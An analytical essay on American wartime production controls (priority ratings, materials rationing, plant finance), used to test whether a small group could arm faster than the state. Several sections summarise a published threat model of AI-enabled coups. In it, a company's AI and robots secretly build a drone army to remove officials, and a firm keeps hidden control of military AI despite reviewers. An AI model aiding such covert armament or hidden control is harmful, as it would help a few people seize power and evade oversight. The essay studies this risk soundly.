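# State Command Powers Behind Wartime Production Surges, and Whether a Small Group Could Do Without Them

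## The argument and its premises

Annual munitions production in the United States rose about twenty-two-fold between 1940 and 1944, from $2.8 billion to $61.3 billion at constant prices. This is the best-documented case of a production surge, a rise in the output of a class of goods by several times within a few years. The figures come from the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw American industrial mobilisation from January 1942. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) lists them beside estimates of the share of the economy that went to national security.

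| Year | Munitions output ($ billion, 1943 unit costs) | Multiple of the year before | National security spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 29.8 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 | 42.1 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 | 44.7 |

The Board calculated output in "1943 unit costs" by multiplying the number of tanks, ships and shells by what each item cost in 1943, so the series tracks quantities and excludes inflation. The measure is still rough, because weapons changed from year to year and many contracts repaid the maker's costs plus a fee, so weapon prices were not much like market prices. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war factories in early 1943 were only about three quarters as efficient as comparable civilian factories had been in 1939. His corrected series is lower, but it grew by a factor of 1.68 between 1942 and 1943,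 close to the Board's 1.78.

### Ordering and paying

The government that bought all this had both a great deal of money and legal powers that no private buyer has. The dispute is over how much each contributed.

A steel mill might have two customers, one making tanks and the other refrigerators, and too little steel for both. If the tank maker has only purchasing power, it can offer more per ton. The mill will probably sell, but it is free to refuse. Its owners may value the older customer, doubt that the tank orders will last, or dislike what the tanks are for. The refrigerator maker can also raise its bid, which makes steel more expensive for everyone. Command power is the legal authority to make others supply, work, stop producing or hand over property, whether or not they would agree to do so at the price offered. A government with command power can put a priority rating on the tank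 order, which the mill must then fill before orders with a lower rating or none. It can also ban refrigerator production, which leaves the mill with one customer.

A tank maker with enough money can buy steel without the power to order its delivery, so the fact that wartime governments held command powers does little to show that they needed them. The argument depends on how much more those governments got by ordering, or how much sooner they got it, than they would have by paying. The difference should be largest when a seller has a reason to refuse that a higher price wouldn't overcome, as a steel mill's owners would if they suspected a customer of arming for a coup.

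The powers covered materials, finance, labour and plants. Governments could rank orders by priority and divide a scarce metal among its users in set quantities (allocation). They could tax, borrow and create money on a scale nobody else could match, and use it to pay for factories that private firms would run. They could draft men into the forces, exempt those whose work they needed and, in some countries, send workers to a job or forbid them to leave it. They could also requisition property, normally with compensation, and order factories to stop making civilian goods.

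Finance fits the definition of command least well, because a contractor who takes government money for a new factory does so willingly. The compulsion falls on taxpayers and on anyone holding cash. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the Treasury paid for part of the munitions by selling bonds to the Federal Reserve, which created new money to buy them, and that inflation followed. A private group can borrow, but it can't have a central bank create money to buy its bonds.

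### The premises

People drew lessons from wartime economies long before anyone worried about AI. Bernard Baruch, who ran the American War Industries Board in the First World War, argued afterwards that a country at war should freeze prices and let a single bureau under a single chief decide who got what. The British economist Lionel Robbins thought that private firms simply could not respond with enough speed or singleness of purpose. The newer lesson concerns a small group, meaning a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company, who do not yet control the state. If even governments had to use compulsion to arm quickly, such a group should be unable to arm quickly without it. In steps:

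1. The wartime surges depended on the four powers, over materials, finance, labour and plants.
2. Only whoever holds the state has those powers.
3. A group without them cannot produce arms at comparable rates.
4. Advanced AI does not supply what such a group lacks.

Therefore a small group cannot outbuild the state's forces before it has taken the state.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and it needs a strong reading of "depended", because if the powers only saved a few months, a patient group could do without them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that central control explains the American result. They liken the mobilisation to the California gold rush: firms and workers rushed in once they saw what the government would pay, and much of the coordination happened through the market. Their case weakens premise 1 for materials and labour, but much less for finance, because in their account too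 the boom lasted only as long as the government was willing to pay for it.

The American government let its contractors use some of its authority, which makes Premise 2 less simple as a point of law than it looks. A private firm with a rated order could pass a rating on to its own subcontractors, and so exercised command power in a small way.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two, because a group that lacks the powers might have a substitute for them. Premise 4 excludes only one possible substitute, AI, and omits the obvious one, a very large amount of money. Anyone defending the argument has to address AI and money both separately and together, since the AI may be the source of the money.

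### The force that a company builds for itself

The argument is an objection to a scenario in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The report describes four ways to stage one with military AI. In three of them, the state has already given autonomous systems a large role in its own forces, and the plotters command those systems, corrupt them in advance or hack them. In the fourth, which does not require this, the plotters build their own armed force quickly and in secret. Davidson called this "self-built hard power" in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

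Forethought gives the example of a company whose AI systems take over the work of developing AI, then other desk work, then physical work. The company replaces its own employees and makes years' worth of inventions in months. It takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials, and he names himself acting head of state. Forethought also considers a president or general who abuses procurement to equip a personal guard. The argument from command powers hardly applies to that person, who already controls part of the state.

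The two sides mostly agree on the history. Davidson and his co-authors grant that building a serious armed force today takes many people a long time, in plain view, and that a government would notice a private army and shut it down. They dispute premise 4. They expect a single project's AI to put more thought into military research within months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and they expect machines to do the manufacturing, with no human workers who might reveal the plan. As Davidson and his co-authors stress, these are forecasts about systems far more capable than those of 2025.

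In the story, the company acquires its factories while it looks like an ordinary, extremely successful business, and converts them to making weapons only at the end. By then it owns the plants and the robots, so it doesn't need a wartime statute to change what they make. The wartime comparison therefore applies mainly to the long first stage, when the company has to get steel, land, electricity and components from people who can refuse, and much less to the last few weeks.

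Davidson does see obstacles for companies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, he considers a company that tries to keep secret control of the weapons it helps the state design. It would have to control hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment while military reviewers looked for hidden control, and he thinks this might be impossible. A company with its own arms factories would avoid those reviewers, but it would still have to design the weapons and the software that flies them.

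The argument also would not apply to a group that gained power without building weapons, a possibility close to the one in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. And a group may not need to "outbuild" its opponents, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Three meanings of "comparable rates"

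Premise 3 is that a group without state command powers cannot match the wartime rates. Whether this is true depends on which rate is meant.

A production surge could be measured by its yearly growth factor, which is this year's output divided by last year's. For American munitions the highest was 3.7, in 1942. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects such factors for individual goods. Output of American fighter planes was growing 1.25 times a year before the wartime shock and 2.8 times a year after it, and synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65 times a year. On this measure premise 3 is false. The paper estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, which is a factor of four a year, reached without a wartime economy. Denain and Rivière put little trust in the trend, because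 going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Any small producer can reach a very high growth factor, so a government can learn very little from it about whether to be afraid.

Absolute output, the number of drones or shells made in a year, is what would matter in a fight, and a small group starts with far less of it than a state. A firm in 1944 with resources equal to one per cent of the American economy would have had roughly $2 billion. If it had spent all of it on arms at the government's unit costs, it would have got fewer than the country produced in 1940, before the surge had properly begun.

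The third possible meaning is the share of the economy that goes to arms, which in the American case rose from 2.2 to 44.7 per cent. A private group can raise this share only by buying, and it has to outbid every other user of the same workers and metal. Premise 3 is most believable here. Denain and Rivière say the wartime cases may be too hopeful a guide for robots, and one reason they give is the power to redirect whole industries. As a counterpoint, they say that demand for machines that can replace manual labour might be larger, in economic terms, than any shock in their table.

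The argument's conclusion is about outbuilding the state, so it depends on absolute output. The growth factor and the share matter because they determine how soon a group could produce more than the state.

### Moving an economy and multiplying one

Spending on national security rose about thirty-one-fold between 1940 and 1944, from $3.0 billion to $92.0 billion at 1943 prices, according to estimates by the economist John Kendrick, reproduced by Landon-Lane and Rockoff. GDP rose by only about half, from $135.4 billion to $205.6 billion, so the share spent on national security rose about twentyfold. The American surge therefore came overwhelmingly from moving existing workers, plants and materials to military production. Car factories switched to military vehicles, and the army could take trucks straight off civilian production lines. Some of the growth in GDP also drew on existing workers,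 since unemployed people took jobs. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that munitions output grew faster in months when more unemployed workers were available.

Reallocation involved raising productivity as well as moving workers. Employment in the munitions industry slightly more than doubled, from 4.4 million in September 1940 to 10.2 million three years later, while output per worker rose nearly eightfold. New plants specialised in a single model, recruits learned their jobs, and long production runs lowered costs. A country trying to copy the surge needs time for these changes, whatever powers its government holds.

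Reallocation also has a ceiling, because the share cannot pass 100 per cent and people still need food. The fall in the yearly factor from 3.7 to 1.1 suggests that the economy was nearing this ceiling, but it is weaker evidence because by the second half of 1943 the government could see that it would soon have enough weapons and was preparing to cut its orders.

Self-reproducing growth is different because machines build more machines, which build more in turn, so capacity compounds until an input they don't produce runs short. The natural measure is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. *The Labor-From-Factories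 Explosion* puts the usual time for factories to double physical capital today at a few weeks to a few months.

American munitions output in 1942 was growing fast enough to double in a little over six months, so at its quickest the wartime surge beat the one-year doubling time, but it couldn't sustain that rate. Compounding growth could in principle continue, and a small group's prospects depend on how fast it compounds. A group that starts with a thousandth of the state's capacity to make arms needs ten doublings to draw level. That takes a decade at one doubling a year, which gives a government ample time to notice, but only two and a half years at one every three months. Both calculations assume that the state's own capacity doesn't grow, which favors the group.

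The record of the 1940s cannot show which of these doubling times is more accurate, because no country then had machines that could reproduce themselves without workers. Denain and Rivière mostly set the question aside. They expect robots building robots to become important only after many capable robots are already at work, and until then they assume ordinary factories that have human staff and buy motors and gears from outside suppliers.

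## Priority ratings and the rationing of materials

In wartime America, the government assigned priority ratings to orders, and a manufacturer that bought motors and gears from suppliers had to wait behind every order rated above its own. Congress authorised the ratings in an act of June 28, 1940, about a year and a half before the country entered the war.

Under allocation, officials instead give each user of a scarce material a set quantity. Suppose two tank makers each order 80 tons of copper from a mill that has 100. Under priority ratings, the higher-rated order gets its 80 tons and the other gets 20. If the ratings are equal, the order that arrived first is filled first. Under allocation, officials could give each firm 50 tons, or one 60 and the other 40, depending on where they think the copper will do the most good. *Full Tide of War*, part of the government's official history published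 in 1946, likens ratings to a queue with the military at its head, and allocation to rationing.

### From the contract to the mill

The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) explains how priority ratings passed from contractors to suppliers at the end of 1941, just before the War Production Board took over the system. An army officer who placed a contract for tanks gave it the rating listed for tanks in the Priorities Directive, which ranked finished military items by importance. The tank maker bought engines and bearings from other firms, which needed the same rating to get steel. It therefore filled out a form extending the rating to them, and a field officer countersigned the form to certify that the quantities were no larger than the tanks required. Those firms passed the rating on to their own suppliers. A steel mill that received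 a bearing firm's order with the army's rating had to fill it before a bigger customer's unrated order.

Firms without a military contract could get ratings too. A manufacturer could apply for a rating one purchase at a time, and officials handled several thousand such applications a day. To save paperwork, the government issued blanket ratings to whole industries, from heavy bombers to canning machinery, and gave an automatic A-10 rating to materials for repair and maintenance. A rating for a construction project above $50,000 needed approval from a committee of military and civilian officials.

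The Office of Production Management described priority ratings as a control that started at the finished product and worked down to the raw material, and allocation as one that started at the raw material and worked up. Limitation orders, which restricted or banned production of a civilian good, made both easier to run by removing some competing demand.

### Why every order became urgent

The first scale had three letters, A, B and C, each divided into ten bands, with A-1 at the top. It soon suffered from what people at the time called priorities inflation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute this to the incentives of the people who assigned ratings. An official could be blamed if he gave a contract a low rating and it ran late, but nobody would blame him for a high one. Prime contractors could rate their own subcontracts, and they also chose A-1. An A-1 rating soon became only a "hunting license",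 which let a firm look for materials but did not secure any.

In November 1941 officials split the A-1 rating into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j. When those filled up with orders, officials added higher ones, with AAA at the top of the final scale. Each new grade was useful only while few orders had it. The scale eventually stabilized, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff credit this to the abundance of raw materials by then.

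Ratings had inflated so far by November 1941 that an A rating by itself hardly helped anyone get copper. That month, 97.5 per cent of the copper under allocation went to orders rated A-1 to A-10. The Office of Production Management expected a supply of 1,752,000 tons in 1942, and calculated that if this pattern continued, only 44,000 tons would be left for all other orders. The whole country had used 1,002,000 tons in 1940. Civilians would not have fared quite as badly as this suggests, because the A ratings also covered machine tools, health supplies and repairs.

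One problem was that officials could assign a high rating without giving anything up, whereas a firm bidding for steel has to spend its own money and so has a reason to bid high only when the need is real. Ratings also specified no quantity or date. According to *Full Tide of War*, a manufacturer with more top-rated orders for components than it could fill at once had to take them in order of arrival, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) also pointed out that if somebody had scheduled more ammunition than the strategy required, its high rating would help divert scarce metal from more pressing uses.

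### When a rating is worth having

Priority ratings matter most when steel is short and the law holds its price down. Buyers want more steel at the official price than the mills can supply, and a richer buyer can't legally offer more to get served first. When there is enough steel for everybody, a rating is worth very little. When steel is short but its price is free to move, the price rises until some buyers drop out. Anyone with enough money can still get steel, so a rating mainly spares its holder the higher price.

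The United States was in this last position in 1942. Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act and the Stabilization Act that year. *The United States at War*, the official history to which *Full Tide of War* belongs, treats both as part of the fight against inflation. That August, the Office of War Information's weekly bulletin, *Victory*, reported an investigation into a suspected black market in steel. One would expect a black market if some buyers were willing to pay more than the legal price.

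The wartime government needed priority ratings partly because it had chosen to hold prices down, so its reliance on them is weak evidence that a small group buying in an uncontrolled market would need them. A very rich company could outbid other users of steel if the mills were willing to sell to it. But if the government froze prices and rated its own orders, the company could no longer outbid anyone, and its orders would be filled last. A state may therefore find its power over materials more useful for holding back a rich rival than for speeding up its own production.

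### The dispute over what was feasible

Ratings could only allocate the materials that existed, and by early 1942 the government had scheduled more weapons than its own economists thought the country could make. Robert Nathan chaired the War Production Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets led its research staff. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that at the committee's first meeting, on February 20, 1942, Nathan presented an estimate that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. The plans for 1942 had totaled $35 billion in December, but increases for the allies, merchant ships, the Navy and new plants had since raised them to $47 billion. The Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, decided to aim for $47 billion anyway.

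The size of the overshoot depends on which programmes one counts. *Full Tide of War* puts the services' combined programmes in January 1942 at about $60 billion, against the same $40 billion. Industry exceeded the $40 billion by about ten per cent, so it was not a hard limit.

The official historians thought impossible targets did real damage. Each supply officer placed contracts wherever he could find a producer. The producers hired workers and ordered machinery and metal, and their suppliers tried to expand as well, until everyone was short of something. During the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for eighteen months, while escort vessels the Navy needed against submarines went without.

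The dispute peaked that autumn. On October 6, Nathan told the Board that the programmes for 1943 totalled $115 billion and were impossible to achieve. Kendrick's estimate of all national security spending in 1943, $80.4 billion, supports his judgment. Generals and admirals defended their programmes and wanted the Board to eliminate various civilian products. But Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the total, and the services began to reduce their plans. By November 12, the Army had cut its 1942 supply programme from $62 billion at the start of the year to $31 billion, roughly what it received.

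To cut these programmes, somebody had to make the government's competing buyers agree on a total, but this required no power over suppliers. A company building up its own factories would have a single budget, so it could avoid much of this trouble, though it would still have to compete with outside buyers.

### The Production Requirements Plan

The Board first tried to replace the old ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each quarter, every plant reported what it expected to make, which materials it needed, how much of them it had in stock and the ratings on its orders. The Board then decided how much of each material the plant could buy and with what rating. This took the power to rate orders for raw materials away from prime contractors, who had caused much of the inflation in ratings. Nobody knew the total demand for each material, and the Board hoped to learn it by adding up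 the reports.

Firms could join the plan from December 1941, and *Full Tide of War* says it became compulsory for some 10,000 larger war contractors in October 1942. The Board now had to make decisions for thousands of individual plants every quarter. According to the Office of War Information, the Board told firms before the deadline for the October applications that they could order part of what they had requested if its answer did not arrive in time.

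Landon-Lane and Rockoff repeat an earlier history's explanation that the staff was too small, had too little time to organise and faced opposition within the Board. The Army's supply command and some large industrialists also called the plan unworkable. The Army had a stake in the matter, because the plan left civilians at the Board to divide the metal. The plan did some good, since the reports uncovered large excess stocks.

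### The Controlled Materials Plan

In September 1942 Nelson made Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, a vice chairman in charge of materials. Eberstadt brought together the backers of the rival proposals, with British advisers flown over for the purpose, and worked out a compromise called the Controlled Materials Plan. Announced on November 2, 1942, the plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium among government agencies and their contractors. It went into partial operation on April 1, 1943, and became compulsory on July 1.

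1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programme required. Contractors supplied bills of materials for this. Under the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), these had to show the weight of metal in each product, including what would become scrap, and could also show how many months before delivery it had to arrive.
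2. The Board compared the estimates with the supply it expected from the mills. Its Requirements Committee then gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit the allotment and divided the metal among its main contractors. Each contractor received an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, which identified the programme and the month.
4. Contractors gave part of their allotments to their subcontractors, who did the same with theirs, so the number accompanied each order down to the mill.
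5. The mill filled the order and reported its shipments to the Board.

Cheating was a crime, punishable by a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. There were seven claimant agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute counted fourteen by August 1943. A manufacturer that sold standard products to many different customers could get its metal directly from the Board, because tracing each item back to one agency would have been hard.

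The carbon steel figures, in millions of short tons, come from the Board's reports on the plan, as reproduced by Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

| | July–September 1943 | October–December 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' stated requirements | not available | 19.60 |
| Estimated supply | 14.75 | 15.38 |
| Allotted to agencies | 16.38 | 16.70 |
| Issued by agencies to main contractors | 15.26 | 15.89 |

In the last quarter the agencies asked for 27.5 per cent more steel than the Board expected the mills to produce. Some of this was padding, since an agency that expected a cut had reason to ask for more than it needed. The Board allotted them about 85 per cent of what they asked for (16.9 million tons in the study's text, 16.7 million in its table). This was still more than the expected supply, perhaps because the Board wanted to keep pressure on the mills.

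The Board was surprised that between July and September the agencies issued ration tickets for only 93 per cent of the steel they were entitled to. The orders that reached the mills appear to have been smaller still. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that the tickets were not worth much, because people don't usually lose valuable tickets. Hoarding could explain some of the loss and would fit with a shortage, but the other likely reasons, such as inflated requests and contracts that had since shrunk, would not. The inference is stronger for aluminium than for carbon steel. At the end of 1943 agencies issued their contractors tickets for only 88 per cent of the available aluminium, but for 3 per cent more carbon steel than was available.

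Historians disagree on whether the plan tightened control or loosened it. *Full Tide of War* describes the Board using the three metals to steer the whole industrial economy. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the plan a retreat, because it covered far fewer materials than its predecessor and left agencies and contractors to divide up the metal themselves. Both descriptions are partly right, since the Board kept firm control of the totals but gave up trying to manage each plant.

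Ratings also continued under the plan. A factory might have orders for valves from a shipyard and a synthetic rubber plant, both with enough steel allotted to them, and somebody still had to decide which to make first. The Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that built the atomic bomb, listed ratings, allotments and direct orders among the instruments it used.

In February 1943 the Board also introduced General Scheduling Order M-293, a much more direct control over valves, motors and other components. Nobody could order the scarcest components without the Board's approval. The Board could choose which plant would make them, and the manufacturer had to accept the order if it got its regular price and terms. This was direct command of production, and it did not depend on the rationing of metal.

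### What the monthly figures show

For decades, the Controlled Materials Plan got most of the credit for the American surge. Eliot Janeway's *The Struggle for Survival* (1951), which became the most influential account of the mobilisation, credited the plan with almost doubling munitions output between 1942 and 1943. The Army's official history compared the plan's launch to D-Day. The economic historian Alan Milward was more cautious, but he suggested that there wouldn't have been enough steel for landing craft without the plan.

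Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual figures can't show whether output rose before or after the plan, so they use the War Production Board's monthly index of munitions. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Kuznets's quarterly estimates, which correct for the inefficiency of new war factories, rose only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year. Production of the metals soon fell for lack of orders, with copper peaking in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March.

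They also looked for trend breaks, meaning months in which the rate of growth changed by more than chance would explain. They used one method to test every possible month and find the one where a change fits the data best, and another that allows for several breaks at once. Both methods show the same two breaks in total munitions. In January 1942 the trend rose from about 0.65 index points a month to 4.35, and in December 1943 it turned slightly negative. The total shows no break when the plan began.

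Growth in some categories did change between Eberstadt's announcement and the plan's trial start. Growth in gun production slowed in January 1943. Growth in ammunition output rose from 2.45 points a month to 2.84 in February, three months after the announcement and two months before the trial. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it unlikely that manufacturers were preparing for the plan. The Board had so little credibility by then that *Business Week* put quotation marks around "final" when it reported the latest final plan. A firm that did believe in the plan would have had a reason to hoard steel before rationing began.

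Their other statistical test provides little evidence either way. They relate monthly growth in munitions to the number of unemployed workers and to whether the plan was in force, using only the months up to peak output. The plan appears to add 1.16 percentage points to monthly growth, but the estimate is not statistically significant. The t-statistic of 0.41 implies a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95 per cent range of roughly minus 4.5 to plus 7 points a month, which is consistent with either a large benefit or serious harm. The plan was in force for too few of those months to estimate its effect precisely, so the case against Janeway has to rest on the dates.

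The plan could also have helped without raising output, by getting more weapons out of each ton of metal. The ratio of munitions to steel peaked in December 1943, but it had already been climbing steadily before the plan. The ratio for copper, aluminium and similar metals jumped more, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute to aircraft makers using up their stocks because they expected cuts in their orders.

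### Ships and aircraft

If rationing helped anywhere, it should have helped the Maritime Commission's shipyards, which used enormous amounts of carbon steel, probably the controlled metal in shortest supply. Output per hour of labour in these yards rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this rise as the most the plan could have added. The plan probably added much less, because several studies attribute most of the wartime yards' productivity gains to long production runs. In interviews, for example, people who had built destroyers mentioned using standard templates to cut parts.

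The yards' steel stocks also fell to a low in August 1943, which is consistent with rationing having discouraged hoarding. But the stocks had begun to fall after May, and they later returned to their earlier level. By 1944 the yards were turning to faster ships, and shortages of propulsion machinery and skill held them back more than shortages of steel did.

Aircraft offer the plan's defenders a better case, but much of the gain seems to have come while the plan's main mechanism was not operating. Production rose until March 1944, and productivity kept climbing for several quarters after July 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff admit that the timing alone can't rule out some effect. However, the office that divided up aluminium for aircraft seems to have avoided the plan at first. It overstated its requirements, received less than it had asked for and then did not cut the aircraft programme to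 match. One history describes a double set of books. The office brought its stated needs into line with production only after two quarters, when aluminium output had already peaked and aircraft output was two months from its peak.

This evidence is enough to reject Janeway's claim that the plan produced the surge. It is less damaging to Milward's claim, because his landing craft example concerns which weapons were made. In 1942 the Planning Committee had complained that easy items were ahead of schedule while the harder items needed with them were behind. If rationing moved steel from surplus trucks to landing craft, the Army would be much better equipped for an invasion, but total munitions output might not change at all. An index of total munitions can't show such an improvement, and an index for all ships probably wouldn't either.

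It is also possible that the plan prevented a collapse. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that once a factory has workers, suppliers and a high rate of output, it should be able to keep going as long as orders come in. That is reasonable for late 1943, when metal was plentiful, but only a year earlier working factories had stopped for lack of materials.

### The gold rush and January 1942

As an alternative to the plan, Landon-Lane and Rockoff tentatively explain the surge by comparing it with the California gold rush. Corporate profits after tax rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, at 1939 prices. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly, but it tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once government-financed plants offered it a good profit at little risk. Workers moved just as quickly. Charlestown, Indiana, grew from 800 people to 15,000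 when DuPont started to build a powder works there. As in California, outsiders did well, most famously Henry Kaiser, who used the war to get into shipbuilding, steel and aircraft.

The comparison captures how fast people move when the pay is good, but it is a weaker argument that compulsion was unimportant. A farmer who left for California in 1849 could have stayed home and kept farming. A car manufacturer in 1942 also had a profitable offer, from the Army, but the government had stopped it from making cars. We therefore can't infer from its decision to build tanks what the money alone would have achieved.

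Landon-Lane and Rockoff's tests can date the January 1942 break, but again they can't separate its possible causes, which all arrived at about the same time. Munitions output began growing nearly seven times as fast that month, and any account of the surge has to explain this change. Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and the country was now at war. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January, the services were placing far larger orders, and the restrictions on civilian goods were tightening. Landon-Lane and Rockoff add that earlier output may have been low because factories take time to build, in which case part of the acceleration was already on its way.

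Landon-Lane and Rockoff do not test the ratings either. They conjecture that studies of other wartime controls would often reach the same result, because the controls did not take full effect until the mobilisation was well advanced. That may be true of many controls, but ratings were in use from the beginning and, although they worked badly, were in force throughout the period of fastest growth. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly data start in July 1940, just after Congress authorised ratings, so there is no earlier period to compare. A better test would compare how long rated and unrated orders for a single component, such as a valve, took to arrive in 1941, and what the buyers paid.

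## Guaranteed finance and guaranteed purchase

A priority rating could get a company its valves sooner, but it gave the company no reason to build a factory that might be useless after the war. American manufacturers remembered that the military had abruptly cancelled its contracts at the end of the First World War, and that firms that had expanded to fill them took heavy losses. War plants were also hard to convert. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) quotes the economist Alexander Field, who says that mass production of tanks and aircraft relied on machine tools built for a single job, and that most of these were scrapped after 1945. Eugene Grace, who ran Bethlehem Steel, accepted that the country needed much more steel capacity, but said he could not justify spending his stockholders' money on new plant that would have "no commercial value".

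### The loan that Curtiss-Wright refused

In May 1940 Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American companies had built about 30,000 in total between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* describes the first attempt to pay for the expansion. Officials asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender founded during the Depression, to finance a plant near Cincinnati where Curtiss-Wright would make more than 12,000 aircraft engines a year.

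Curtiss-Wright turned down the government's loan even though the terms were generous. The government would have lent the whole cost of the plant at 3 per cent, plus $22 million of interest-free working capital. The company would have repaid the principal only out of the price of engines it sold to the Army and Navy, at $800 an engine. The plant was the only security, and the company would have kept it after the war. Clifford Durr, the lender's general counsel, had protested that the company would get a plant at public expense without risking its own credit.

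*The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason, 2020) says that the loan would have left the company in great financial difficulty if the orders never came. This is hard to reconcile with the terms, under which the lender could apparently claim only the plant. American Affairs adds a reason that fits better. Congress had capped the company's profit at 8 per cent of the contract price, and the $800 would have made its profits look larger than they were. If so, Congress had created part of the difficulty, much as price controls had created part of the need for priority ratings.

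### Who would lose if the war ended early

The government tried several instruments over the next two years, and they differed mainly in how much of the firm's possible loss they covered.

The five-year tax write-off removed the least risk for companies. From October 1940 a company could deduct the cost of an approved war plant from its taxable income at 20 per cent a year, instead of the usual 5 per cent for buildings and 10 per cent for equipment. Firms used this for about $6.5 billion of facilities. But a deduction only helps a company that has profits to tax, and a company whose orders stopped would still own an empty plant. Bossie and Mason think firms mostly claimed it for safe projects with a clear peacetime use, which they would probably have built anyway.

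Under an Emergency Plant Facilities contract, the firm borrowed the money and built the plant, and the government repaid the full cost in sixty monthly instalments. The firm could sign the instalments over to its bank. The instalments began only after the firm had finished the plant and obtained a government certificate, so until then the firm and the bank could lose everything they had put in. White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, gives a total of only $342 million for these contracts.

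From 1942 the armed services guaranteed bank loans to their contractors, promising to cover a large part of a bank's loss if a contractor failed to repay. The contractor still owed the money, so a guarantee helped a firm that could not get credit more than one that was afraid to borrow. Banks made 8,771 of these "V loans", worth $10.3 billion, and losses came to about 0.06 per cent. The services made $23 million from the scheme, before administrative costs.

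Advance payments helped suppliers that had to start work before they had a customer. Machine tools often took six months or more to make, and their makers were mostly small firms that could not afford unsold stock. The government therefore placed "pool orders" for standard tools and paid 30 per cent in advance. If the maker found a buyer, it returned the advance; otherwise the government paid the other 70 per cent and stored the tool. Pool orders totalled nearly $2 billion, but the government stored only $23 million worth of tools and later sold most of them.

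Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts covered the risk of running the plant. The government repaid the contractor's audited costs and added a fee agreed in advance, so if a bomber took twice as many hours as expected, the public paid for the extra hours. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains that officials preferred fixed-price contracts, which left overruns with the contractor, for familiar goods and used cost-plus contracts for new products whose costs nobody knew.

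Contractors also gave up some of their possible profit. A 1942 law made larger contracts subject to renegotiation, which typically left the contractor a profit of 5 to 13 per cent. Renegotiation saved the government about $3 billion. Lafond and colleagues note that it also gave contractors less reason to cut costs, although efficient ones could hope for more orders.

The Defense Plant Corporation, founded in August 1940 as a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, paid for factories, kept title to them and leased them to private companies to run. Durr, who designed the arrangement, wanted the government to bear the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, and the operator to bear the risk of running it badly. Curtiss-Wright, which had refused the loan, came back for this kind of finance in 1941.

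### One plant under private finance and under a lease

Suppose an engine plant costs $20 million, makes 5,000 engines a year and would sell for $4 million in peacetime. For each engine, the Army pays the running costs plus $1,000 towards the plant and $400 in profit. These invented figures ignore interest and tax.

If the firm builds the plant with its own or borrowed money and the orders stop after a year, it has received $5 million towards the plant and $2 million in profit. After selling the plant for $4 million, it has lost $9 million. If the orders last four years, the Army pays for the whole plant, and the firm makes $8 million in profit and still has a plant worth $4 million.

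Under a Defense Plant Corporation lease, the firm passes the $1,000 on to the corporation as rent and keeps the $400. It never pays for the plant, so it can't lose money on it. In the table, "the government" means the Army and the corporation together. Running costs are left out, and the Army repays them in every case.

| Gain or loss, $ million | Orders stop after one year | Orders last four years |
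|---|---|---|
| Firm, private finance | −9 | +12 |
| Firm, lease | +2 | +8 |
| Government, private finance | −7 | −28 |
| Government, lease | −18 | −24 |

A firm that thinks a short war and a long one equally likely can expect to make $1.5 million from owning the plant and $5 million from leasing it. It should prefer to own only if it thinks the chance of a long war is above about 73 per cent. The lease costs the government $11 million more if the war is short and $4 million less if it is long, because the government ends up with the plant.

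The tax write-off would do little to change the firm's decision. If the whole plant counted as equipment and the tax rate were 40 per cent, faster deductions would cut the first year's tax by $800,000, compared with a possible loss of $9 million.

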